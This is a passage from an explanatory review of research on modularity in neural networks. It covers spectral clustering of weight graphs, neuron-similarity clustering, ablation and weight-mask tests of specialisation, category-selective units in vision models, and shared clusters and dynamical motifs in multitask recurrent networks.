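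To test whether the clusters come from which connections survive pruning, the researchers also shuffled only the remaining weights and left the zeros in place. These networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones but higher n-cuts than the trained networks, so both the surviving connections and the sizes of their weights contribute to the clustering.

Another experiment used data that should favour a division of labour. Each image in the "halves" datasets is two narrowed MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images side by side. In one version, both halves belong to the same class, and the correct answer is that class. In the other, the halves come from random classes, numbered 0 to 9, and the correct answer is the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. A network could solve the second version by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end.

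For pruned networks on MNIST, the gap between trained networks and shuffles was about 1 percentage point for matching halves and 6 points for different halves. On Fashion-MNIST it was about 3 points for both, though slightly larger for different halves. This supports the idea that separable tasks encourage clusters, although the size of the effect depends on the images. The n-cut doesn't show whether the clusters correspond to the left and right halves.

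Training networks on a mixture of two kinds of images did not lower n-cuts as expected. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images whose vertical lines the network had to count. They reasoned that if each kind of image recruited its own region, the mixture should produce lower n-cuts than either kind alone. With pruning and no dropout, the average n-cut was 7.96 for the mixture, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

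Among the fully connected networks with ordinary initialization, those trained on a mathematical task had the clearest clusters. Each network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials, each a sum of some of the same nine terms, such as x² or x²y², so it could compute each term once and use it for many outputs. Pruned networks without a penalty had an average n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for shuffled versions of them, a gap of about 11 percentage points.

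### Where the result fails

When the networks were divided into only two clusters, none of the 40 pruned networks in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. The trained networks and the shuffled versions both had n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33. Filan and colleagues conclude only that the number of clusters must not be too small.

The algorithm was probably separating the early layers from the late ones, which would explain the low scores of the shuffles. If the weights have no structure, dividing every layer in half gives an n-cut of about 1.0, as in the toy network with equal weights. But in a chain of six layers with the same total weight between each neighbouring pair, cutting the middle connection gives 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight between layers, so comparing a network with its shuffles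 can't show whether such a division is unusual. In divisions with more clusters, some of the groups may also be partly groups of layers.

Small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels also failed the test after pruning. None was more clusterable than all its shuffles, with or without dropout or a penalty. In most conditions, the networks had a higher average n-cut than their shuffles. Without pruning, only networks trained with the L2 penalty passed consistently. A larger convolutional network, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, passed reliably only with both pruning and dropout.

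Results for fully connected networks were also mixed on CIFAR-10. In the 2020 version, which used four clusters and greyscale images, only one of ten pruned networks trained without dropout was more clusterable than all 320 shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all the shuffles.

The L1 penalty produced the strangest results. Pruned MNIST networks trained with it had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. This is probably because the penalty leaves few large weights, concentrated on some of the neurons. Shuffling scatters these weights across the layer, where they form small fragments with almost no connection to the rest of the network. Such fragments add almost nothing to the n-cut, however small they are.

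Filan and colleagues had a related problem with the L2 penalty, where some networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become practically disconnected. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the L2 results come from a selected set of runs. A low n-cut can therefore come from small fragments as well as from large parts, and distinguishing the two requires checking the sizes of the groups.

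### Training networks to be clusterable

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, separate groups might be bad for performance. Filan and colleagues tested two ways of encouraging them.

The first adds a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the graph, since small eigenvalues make a network easier to cut. It was tested on small networks and MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. With pruning, the penalty reduced the share of weight crossing cluster boundaries from 59% to 46%, and seven of ten networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without the penalty. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small, but the error rate on new images rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Without pruning there was no such loss, but the shuffled versions had lower n-cuts than the trained networks.

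The second method changes only the starting weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which leaves the average size of the weights unchanged. After training and pruning, the MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. This means that about 48% of the weight crossed cluster boundaries instead of 74%. Accuracy was nearly the same.

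This result suggests that separate wiring doesn't harm digit recognition. Ordinary training doesn't produce it, but preserves much of the separation if the network starts with it. The method worked poorly in convolutional networks, where the researchers used a weaker version. Unpruned small networks were about one percentage point below their shuffled versions, while the pruned ones and the VGG networks were not below theirs.

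### What a weight graph leaves out

The graph contains the size of each weight but not its sign. Suppose a1 and a2 are always equally active, and a1 connects to b1 with a weight of 0.9 and a2 with a weight of −0.9. Their effects on b1 cancel, yet the graph shows two strong edges. Some scores keep the sign. For example, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how transformers process rare tokens, gives one that treats positive and negative edges separately.

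In this example, you also need to know that a1 and a2 are equally active, which depends on the data. The graph includes neither the data nor the neurons' activity, so a large weight from a neuron that is almost never active counts as much as one from a neuron that is always active. The graph also leaves out biases, the constants added to each neuron's total, although a strongly negative bias can keep a neuron inactive.

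Two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise output that total. Doubling such a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph's edge weights but not the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues noticed that this kind of rescaling could lower their eigenvalue penalty, so they reset each hidden neuron to a standard scale after every training step.

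Clusters in the graph are therefore candidates for functional modules, but it takes a separate test to tell whether they do different jobs. For this reason, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* measures clustering and specialization separately.

### Grouping neurons by inputs or by outputs

One can also ignore the weights and group neurons that behave alike. Richard Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording did this in *Clustering units in neural networks*, using 249 small networks trained on MNIST and 500 untrained ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and they clustered each layer separately.

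The similarity measures fall into two families. Upstream measures compare what drives two neurons, for example whether their activity rises and falls together across images, or whether both are sensitive to changes in the same pixels. Downstream measures compare the neurons' effects, for example whether changing either one would alter the network's outputs in the same way. Each family has two measures, and each measure is scaled in two ways, which makes eight in total.

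For each measure, they searched for the division with the highest modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that falls inside groups, minus the share expected from each neuron's total similarity alone. The same formula applied to the toy network's weights gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the two groups, and 0 if all weights are equal.

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. They conclude that it makes neurons within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. They suggest that this may also explain dropout's effect on weight clusters.

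Near-duplicate neurons would weaken the best evidence for clusters in digit networks. If a layer's 256 neurons are 32 groups of eight near-copies, its weights form blocks that clustering can keep together and shuffling breaks up. The n-cut then falls below the shuffled baseline even though the network hasn't divided its work into separate functions.

The upstream and downstream groupings agreed very little. Measures within each family usually produced similar groups, but neurons that responded to the same things often affected different outputs. For instance, two neurons might both respond to a closed loop in a digit, while one mainly affects the score for 8 and the other the score for 9. Training reduced the mismatch only slightly. A layer in these networks therefore had no single correct division into functional groups, because the grouping depended on whether "function" meant what a neuron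 responds to or what it affects. The networks were small and the task was simple, so larger networks may behave differently.

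## Does each part of a network do a job of its own?

Researchers have tested in two ways whether parts of a network have their own functions. Some start with a cluster of strongly connected neurons, switch it off and see what the network can no longer do. Others start with a task and search for the weights it needs. Both approaches have found some specialisation, although the weights a task needs don't necessarily match any cluster.

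### Switching off clusters

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used spectral clustering to divide several image networks into groups of neurons, with 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for models trained on ImageNet. Neurons in different layers tend to do different things whichever cluster they are in, so the researchers split each cluster by layer and tested each piece separately. They compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

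They call a group important if the network's accuracy falls when they set all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They call it coherent if its neurons seem to have a common role, which they measured in three ways:

- Class range: they subtracted the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest. A big difference means that some classes depend on the group much more than others.
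- Visualisation score: they constructed an image that produces the strongest total response in the group. If one image can strongly affect all the neurons, they probably detect related features.
- Output certainty: they showed this image to the network and measured how definite its classification was. A definite answer suggests that the group is tied to one class.

To combine the results for a network, Hod and colleagues gave each of its n pieces a rank p among its random groups. The rank is near 0 if the piece beats almost all of them and near 1 if it beats almost none. They then computed the Fisher statistic:

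−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n)/n

A piece that beats all 19 random groups has p = 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the statistic, while one that beats none contributes 0.03. If pieces were no different from random groups, the statistic would be about 0.98. The study also compares each piece's score x with the average score μ of its random groups, using 2x/(x + μ), which is 1 if the two are equal.

The table shows results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

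| Network | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: average of 2x/(x + μ) | Class range: Fisher statistic | Visualisation score: Fisher statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | not tested |

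In all five networks, important clusters were more common than chance would explain. VGG-16's value of 2.54 would result if 58% of its clusters mattered more than all the random groups they were compared with and the rest ranked at random. The equivalent figure for the small convolutional network is 11%. But in three of the networks, the average cluster mattered less than a random group, and in the CIFAR-10 network, removing it did roughly half as much damage as removing a random group. Some clusters therefore matter a great deal, but the network can lose many others with little damage.

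The clusters were generally not specialised by class. Hod and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods, based on single layers or on how similar the neurons' activity was. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the average class range was smaller than for random groups. In some networks this could be because the ablation did less damage overall, but in VGG-16 ablating the clusters did more damage than ablating random groups, and the damage was still spread more evenly over the classes. The visualisation score was reliably better than chance in 15 of the 20 combinations, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster tend to detect related visual features that many classes use.

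The clearest example comes from networks that Hod and colleagues trained to add two digits shown side by side, using images from Filan and colleagues. Almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups were much less selective. This example was an illustration and wasn't part of the study's main tests.

As with the weight clusters, near-copies of the same neuron could explain some of these results, since they would respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues reply that clustering by activity should find copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet it didn't reliably produce more important or coherent groups. In the CIFAR-10 network, however, clustering by activity produced much higher visualisation statistics than clustering by weights (2.34 and 2.67, against 1.46 and 1.00).

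They also retrained that network without dropout or a weight penalty, which should leave fewer copies. The importance statistic rose for the two activity-based methods and fell for the two weight-based ones. For these retrained networks, the paper reports the same numbers for visualisation as for ablation, probably by mistake, so the visualisation numbers can't settle the question.

### Searching for the weights a task needs

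In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with tasks. They studied individual weights because two functions can share a neuron but use different connections. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a score, l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. Every weight starts with a probability of 90%.
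3. Select weights at random according to these probabilities, set the others to zero and run the network on one task only. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to reduce this quantity, and repeat:

   error on the task + α × (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N)

4. At the end, keep every weight with a probability above 50% and remove the rest.

The result is a weight mask. N is the number of weights, and α sets how strongly the method favours removing them. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, so tasks appear to share more weights than they do. The mask removes weights the task needs if α is too large. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on all the tasks together, raising α until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly. The final mask can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights could change what the network computes.

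If task A has its own weights, a network that keeps only the weights in A's mask should do A but not B. Inverting the mask is a stricter test because it removes exactly those weights. If only A needs them, the remaining network should fail at A and still do B. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* uses masks more simply, to count how many of a task's weights lie in each of the network's built-in parts.

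### Addition, multiplication and a second sum

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply a pair of two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified the operation. One network was feedforward, with no loops, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the layers next to the inputs and outputs than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

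In another experiment, the networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output neurons. A network could save weights by using one adder for both. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, since it can't use the same hidden neurons for two sums at once. The LSTM received the pairs either together or one after the other.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on task 1 and then on task 2. With all their weights in place, the networks scored 100% on both tasks.

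| Network | Task 1 and task 2 | Without task 1's weights | Without task 2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition, multiplication | 13%, 69% | 20%, 17% |
| LSTM | addition, multiplication | 2%, 6% | 1%, 2% |
| Feedforward | a + b, c + d | 20%, 94% | 92%, 21% |
| LSTM, pairs together | a + b, c + d | 2%, 100% | 99%, 2% |
| LSTM, pairs in turn | a + b, c + d | 4%, 96% | 99%, 3% |

The two sums show a double dissociation, because the network still did each one with 92 to 100% accuracy after the weights for the other were removed. Addition and multiplication don't show a double dissociation, because removing the weights for multiplication ruined addition too. The two operations are partly separate in the hidden layers, but the weights they share are essential to both.

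The result for the two sums is less striking than it looks, because the test makes a + b almost bound to fail. The connections that bring a and b into the network are useless for c + d, so the inverted mask removes many of them. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test, inverting the mask only in the hidden layers and using a mask trained on both sums in the first and last layers. The LSTM that received the pairs together still did the other sum with 97 to 99% accuracy and got only 16% on the sum whose weights were missing. The feedforward network was less cleanly divided, scoring 62 to 63% on one sum and 7 to 8% on the other.

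When Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers intact, the networks did both sums with about 90% accuracy, even though they had removed the hidden weights for one of the sums. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the sum fairly well. A mask may therefore find only one of several parts that do the same job.

### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks often use different weights for different functions (specialisation) but don't use the same weights wherever they need the same function (reuse). In their experiments, two different operations with the same inputs and outputs shared a substantial proportion of their weights, while two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs shared few. Shared inputs and outputs therefore predicted shared weights better than shared function did.

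The method can detect sharing, so the lack of it here isn't a failure of detection. In one check, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

They attribute this to the difficulty of moving information to the right place in an ordinary network. To use one adder for both sums, the network would have to give it c and d in the same form as a and b, then send each result to the correct output. The network has no separate mechanism for moving the numbers, so the same kind of weights must both move and add them, and learning a second adder may be easier.

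Spare capacity probably matters as well. The feedforward network had five layers, with 2,000 neurons in each hidden layer, but hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 neurons are enough to learn the addition and multiplication task. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task tend to share more weights.

They saw the same effect when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which rearranged the pixels in a different fixed way. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each rearrangement and reused all its later layers. Instead, each new task used few of the earlier tasks' weights until the unused weights ran out. The training procedure was unusual because it learned the weights and masks together and froze the weights that earlier tasks had used.

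A test with language commands had a similar result. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate every kind of command in the test, such as "jump twice", into a sequence of actions. They then learned masks from data that left out certain combinations. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although these followed the same rules as the others. Some of the full networks' weights had apparently been learned for particular combinations rather than for the general rules. On school mathematics problems, networks with masks learned from easy examples also did worse on hard ones.

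### Weights for single image classes

In image networks, Csordás and colleagues looked for weights that matter for only one class. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a mask on images of the other nine. They kept the output layer's mask from training on all ten classes, so that the network could still predict the missing one. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100% for some classes in a 110-layer ResNet. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have a blue background.

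This doesn't contradict Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters rarely specialise by class. A mask trained without aeroplanes removes the weights that the other classes don't need, however scattered those weights are. Spectral clustering doesn't use class information. A class can also depend on a few weights of its own while sharing most of the others.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, found that the 1,000 categories AlexNet distinguishes share many of its weights. For each category, they estimated how much every weight contributed to the category's output neuron, then removed the least useful weights until accuracy fell below a threshold. On average, this removed 45.3% of the weights and lowered accuracy from 52.3% in the intact network to 47.5%, so a typical category's circuit contained more than half of the weights.

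Andrade and Konkle measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. They plot the overlaps in a histogram but don't give an average. Some pairs of categories had quite different circuits, but most had very similar ones. Two circuits that each contained a random 55% of the weights would overlap by about 38%.

### Does a mask find what the network actually uses?

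If a network can add when a mask removes some of its weights, it contains a subnetwork capable of addition, but the full network may add in some other way. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) learned masks for networks whose random weights never changed. Inside an untrained Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but equally accurate on ImageNet.

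This is possible because a large network contains very many subnetworks. If each has a tiny probability q of working well, and we treat S of them as independent, the chance that none of them works is (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021) proves the related result that one can approximate any given network as closely as desired by removing weights from a large enough random network whose weights are all 1 or −1. Learning a mask is therefore a form of training, and it can create an ability that the network didn't have.

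Csordás and colleagues knew of earlier results of this kind, so they tested whether masking changed the computation. They masked about half the layers of their trained networks and left the rest intact. If masking had changed how those layers worked, they should no longer have fitted the others. Accuracy usually fell only a little. The exception was when they masked the early layers of the large feedforward network for the two sums, but a smaller version didn't have this problem.

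They also trained pairs of masks for the same image classes and found an average overlap of 93%. This shows that the search is consistent, but it could still have found the same irrelevant subnetwork twice.

A more direct control is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* for their own tasks, though not for the arithmetic ones. They trained ResNet-50 models to find the odd one out among four images. For example, three images might show one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. They learned one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then tested each mask and its inverse on examples that required only one of the two relations. They ran similar tests on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, with masks for whether a subject or verb was singular or plural.

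The untrained networks also had masks that did one part of the task better than the other, so a working mask is not good evidence of a specialised part in a trained network. The inverted masks, which remove the chosen weights, were more informative. They left an untrained ResNet-50 at chance on both parts of the task, whereas a trained network with separate parts should lose only one ability. With the chosen weights removed, the untrained language model often did better on the part of the task that the mask had targeted, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

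Lepori and colleagues compared the effects of the inverted masks in trained and untrained models. The difference was statistically significant in all four comparisons for the language model but in only three of six for ResNet-50. When the task combined "inside" and "touching", the difference wasn't significant for either. In another task, it was significant for "touching" but not for counting shapes, and the researchers suggest that the network spread the counting more widely. Each comparison used only a few trained networks.

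The untrained ResNet-50 is also a fairly weak control, since it had no learned abilities for the ablation to leave intact. A stricter control would remove equally many randomly chosen weights from each layer of the trained network, much as Hod and colleagues did with neurons.

In one ResNet-50 that had learned both "inside" and counting, Lepori and colleagues measured how much the masks overlapped. Three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 96% in every layer, but three for counting overlapped by only 13 to 52%. The weights common to all the "inside" masks overlapped with those common to all the counting masks by 3 to 12% in the earlier layers and by 24 to 32% in the last two.

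The low figures suggest that the two functions mostly use different weights, but not that they are especially separate. The "inside" masks kept about 27% of the weights and the counting masks about 15%, so random masks of those sizes would overlap by about 11%.

Lepori and colleagues also question whether the results on language commands are evidence against reuse. Csordás and colleagues had looked for the weights that a subset of commands needs, not for those that carry out an operation such as "repeat". A network could have a general part for repetition and still need extra weights for particular commands. This objection doesn't apply to the two sums, where the networks needed exactly the same operation twice and learned largely separate weights for each use.

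Lepori and colleagues found that prior training on ordinary text made the separation in BERT-Small more reliable. The inverted masks damaged the intended function more selectively in the pretrained models than in models trained only on the odd-one-out task. Prior training on images didn't have this effect in ResNet-50.

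## Do networks trained on several tasks give each task its own part?

Csordás and colleagues mainly used arithmetic to test whether tasks share weights. Neuroscientists have trained single unbranched networks on tasks more like those a brain performs, then looked for parts that resemble cortical regions. Several of these networks contained groups of neurons that passed the test of double dissociation. But each group usually handled one kind of image, or one step shared by several tasks, rather than a whole task.

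### Faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one image network to recognise both faces and objects. They then disabled filters (grids of weights) to see which task suffered. They concluded that the network had formed separate systems for faces and objects. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

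MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* describes a network that does general visual processing in its early layers and has parts dedicated to faces only in its final stages. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network." She thinks the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution to visual recognition looks like.

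The split occurs in the last layers, so it may arise partly because recognising a person and recognising an object require different answers. In the arithmetic networks, tasks with separate outputs tended to use separate weights. A network trained without separate tasks can show whether the images alone are enough to cause a split.

### Separate parts without separate tasks

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained such a network. They trained a version of AlexNet without branches on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, with no labels for faces or any other category. Their training method, Barlow Twins, makes two altered versions of each photograph. It rewards the network for giving both versions nearly the same output and for keeping the numbers in the output as independent of one another as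 possible. The network thus learns to tell each image from all the others.

To find specialised neurons, the researchers used a procedure from brain scanning. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects, and used a statistical test to mark the neurons that responded more to one category than to the others. In the first fully connected layer of the trained network, 35.7% of neurons preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, only 14.6% did, and their preferences were weaker. The preferences carried over to a second set of pictures only in the trained network. Selective neurons also became more common and more selective in its later layers, which fits the late split that Dobs and colleagues found.

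Prince and colleagues then switched off all the face neurons in the network, and did the same for each of the other three groups. They measured the damage with a simple classifier they had trained to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories using the network's last hidden layer. With the network intact, the classifier's top-five accuracy was 61.5%.

Switching off the face neurons lowered this accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points for the ten categories it affected most. Switching off the scene neurons raised it by 2.4 points for the same ten. The other groups showed similar contrasts. The researchers chose the ten categories with one set of images and measured the damage with another, so the contrast isn't just a result of selecting on noise, but it describes only the most affected categories.

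Comparing the damage across all 1,000 categories avoids that problem. If some categories were just easier to damage, they would be damaged whichever group was switched off, and the groups' patterns of damage would be positively correlated. The average correlation between two groups' patterns was 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. When the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer were switched off, the damage varied little between categories.

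The face neurons in different layers also appear to work together. When the researchers silenced them only in the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell much more than its response to other pictures. This is evidence that the face neurons form a pathway through several layers, which is a larger unit than a group of similar neurons in one layer.

The groups have distinct functions, but "face" and "word" describe only some of what they respond to. ImageNet has no category for faces, and losing the face neurons most impaired the recognition of several dog breeds and of objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Losing the word neurons impaired the recognition of insects and padlocks.

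These results seem to conflict with those of Hod and colleagues, who found that disabling a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than disabling a random group of neurons. But Hod and colleagues mostly chose neurons by their connections, while Prince and colleagues chose them by what excites them. Functional modules can exist where clustering the weights doesn't find them.

A network therefore doesn't need several tasks to develop separate parts, although several tasks may sharpen the separation. One general objective was enough when the images were varied. Prince and colleagues also found selective neurons in a network trained on the single task of classifying ImageNet pictures. They argue that the "diet" of images determines what the neurons prefer, so varied images can produce the separation that Dobs and colleagues attributed to separate tasks.

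Prince and colleagues see the face neurons as one aspect of a code that the whole layer uses to distinguish all kinds of images, and they don't regard the groups as independent modules. To support this, they trained another AlexNet only to recognise 3,372 people. Its features predicted activity in one part of the human fusiform face area with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the general network's face neurons.

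Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, tested the resemblance more broadly by measuring preferences for properties such as curvature, animacy and real-world size. Face and scene neurons in self-supervised networks reproduced most of the effects known from the corresponding brain regions. This makes the networks better models of the brain, but it doesn't show how separate their parts are.

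### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

The clearest evidence on many tasks comes from recurrent networks. Guangyu Robert Yang, a former graduate student in Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University, said in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) that this work began by asking why the brain has multiple areas. The intuition was that doing many tasks requires specialisation, which produces areas.

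Wang's group trained each network on 20 tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to monkeys. In the Go task, the network sees a direction and must respond in that direction. The Anti task requires a response in the opposite direction. Delayed versions add a period in which the network must remember the stimulus, and decision tasks require it to pick the stronger of two stimuli. Stimuli can arrive through two channels, called modalities, which stand for features such as motion and colour.

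The standard network had 256 recurrent neurons, each able to connect to all the others. All tasks used the same stimulus inputs and the same outputs. Each task also had its own rule input, which stayed on throughout the trial to indicate which task to perform. Training mixed the tasks at random.

The researchers grouped the neurons by a measure they call task variance.

1. For each neuron and each task, they calculated how much the neuron's activity varied between different stimuli, with the noise removed. A neuron that reacts identically to every stimulus has a task variance of zero in that task.
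2. They divided each neuron's 20 values by the largest of them. A neuron with a variance of 0.4 in the Go task, 0.2 in the Anti task and none elsewhere gets the values 1, 0.5 and eighteen zeros.
3. They applied k-means to these lists of 20 numbers, which puts neurons that are involved in the same tasks into the same group. They chose the number of groups that made the groups most distinct relative to their internal spread.

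The example network had about 15 clusters. By switching these off one at a time, the researchers found that one cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions about the first and the second modality. Another was used in both the decision tasks and the tasks that required comparing a stimulus with a remembered one. The clusters mostly corresponded to processes shared by several of the 20 tasks, rather than to individual tasks.

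For pairs of tasks, Wang's group used a simpler score. If TV(A) and TV(B) are a neuron's variances in tasks A and B, the score is

(TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

A neuron with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8, so it is involved mainly in task A. A score near zero means the neuron is about equally involved in both tasks.

The researchers applied this score to two decision tasks that present both modalities but require the network to ignore one of them. Most neurons fell into three groups, one for each task and one for both. Removing either task's own group left the network unable to do that task but still able to do the others, which is a double dissociation. Removing the shared group impaired every decision task.

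Each private group excites itself and inhibits the other, and both excite the shared group. The rule input for one task suppresses the other task's private group. The private groups thus select the relevant modality, while the shared group makes the decision. A weight graph of the kind Filan and colleagues used ignores signs, so the strong inhibition between the two private groups would favor putting them in the same cluster.

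Clusters didn't appear in every network. Wang's group trained 256 networks, one for each combination of several design choices. The activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activity, mattered most. With either of two functions that never go negative and have no upper limit, more than 80% of the networks had more than five clusters. With either of two functions that level off at a maximum, about 80% had only two, the fewest the algorithm allowed. The group couldn't explain the difference.

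### Shared pieces of dynamics

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied similar networks trained on 15 tasks. To explain why switching off a cluster affects only some tasks, they argue that the basic part is a pattern of activity over time rather than a group of neurons.

The state of a network is the list of all its neurons' activities at one moment. In these networks the state h changes according to

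τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + W_in u + b)

Here u is the input, W holds the weights between the recurrent neurons, W_in holds the weights from the input, b holds the biases, σ is the activation function and τ sets the speed. The equation omits noise. At a fixed point the right-hand side is zero, so the state stays constant as long as the input does. Nearby states move towards a stable fixed point and away from an unstable one.

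A ring of stable fixed points can store a direction, because each position on the ring stands for one angle. In a task where the network must remember a direction and respond later, the stimulus pushes the network's state towards one side, and when the stimulus disappears the state settles on the nearby part of the ring. At first the ring is oriented so that the state's position on it doesn't affect the output. For example, an output that computes x − y doesn't change when x and y rise by the same amount. The signal to respond changes the input, which tilts the ring so that the output depends on the stored angle.

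Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure a dynamical motif. Other motifs push the state away from a boundary between two categories, or turn a stimulus into its opposite direction. To test whether tasks A and B share a motif, they gave the network a mixture of the two tasks' inputs:

(1 − α) × input for A + α × input for B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly from one task to the other. Two tasks that required memory of a direction, one for each modality, shared a ring. Two categorisation tasks shared a pair of stable points, which stored only the category of the stimulus. When they compared a delayed Anti task with an immediate Go task, the relevant fixed point jumped, which suggests separate motifs. The method is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out, because a different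 path between the two inputs might show a smooth change.

Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters in networks that used tanh, an activation function with values between −1 and 1, but the clusters were combinations of neurons rather than sets of them. They argue that interfering motifs must occupy independent directions of activity. If activity can't be negative and training penalises high activity, giving each motif its own neurons achieves this with the smallest penalty. Saha and colleagues made a related point with functions that depend on sums and differences of neurons.

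The explanation may be incomplete. Wang's group also found few clusters with a rectified tanh, which never goes negative but does level off. Excluding negative activity is therefore probably not enough to produce clear groups of neurons.

### What each account predicts

Wang's group proposes that clusters carry out processes shared between tasks, so losing a cluster should impair the whole family of tasks that uses its process. Driscoll and colleagues predict the same, and also predict which moment of a task should fail. The results contradict the simpler view that each task has its own part, under which switching off one part would ruin only one task.

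They confirmed this in a 128-neuron network. Removing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points and the path of the state hardly changed during the stimulus, but during the response the ring no longer tilted far enough for the output to read it. Removing the cluster for Anti stimuli left the fixed points of an ordinary memory task almost unchanged.

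The accounts differ more clearly for tanh networks, which have few or no functional parts if those parts are clusters of neurons. If the parts are motifs, removing the right combination of activities should selectively damage one. Driscoll and colleagues found such combinations, but the ablations they describe switched off sets of neurons in a network with positive activities.

Training a network on a new task also tests whether each task has its own part. If so, the network would have to build a new part, presumably by changing its recurrent weights. If it can instead reuse motifs from earlier tasks, it may only need a new rule input that puts its activity in the right region of state space.

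Driscoll and colleagues tested whether networks reuse existing motifs to learn a new task, which required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They first trained networks on other tasks, then froze those weights and trained only the weights from the new rule input, one for each recurrent neuron. Networks trained on just two earlier tasks, one with an opposite response and one with memory, learned the new task about as fast and as well as networks trained on all 14 others. Without earlier experience of opposite responses, learning was slower and more variable. The fixed points provide the evidence that the faster networks reused existing motifs. Success with frozen weights doesn't prove reuse by itself, because some of the networks without that experience eventually formed a new motif for opposite responses through the rule input alone.

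Two tasks that required an immediate judgement about whether stimuli matched had their own motifs, and networks learned these tasks less well by reusing existing motifs than by full training.

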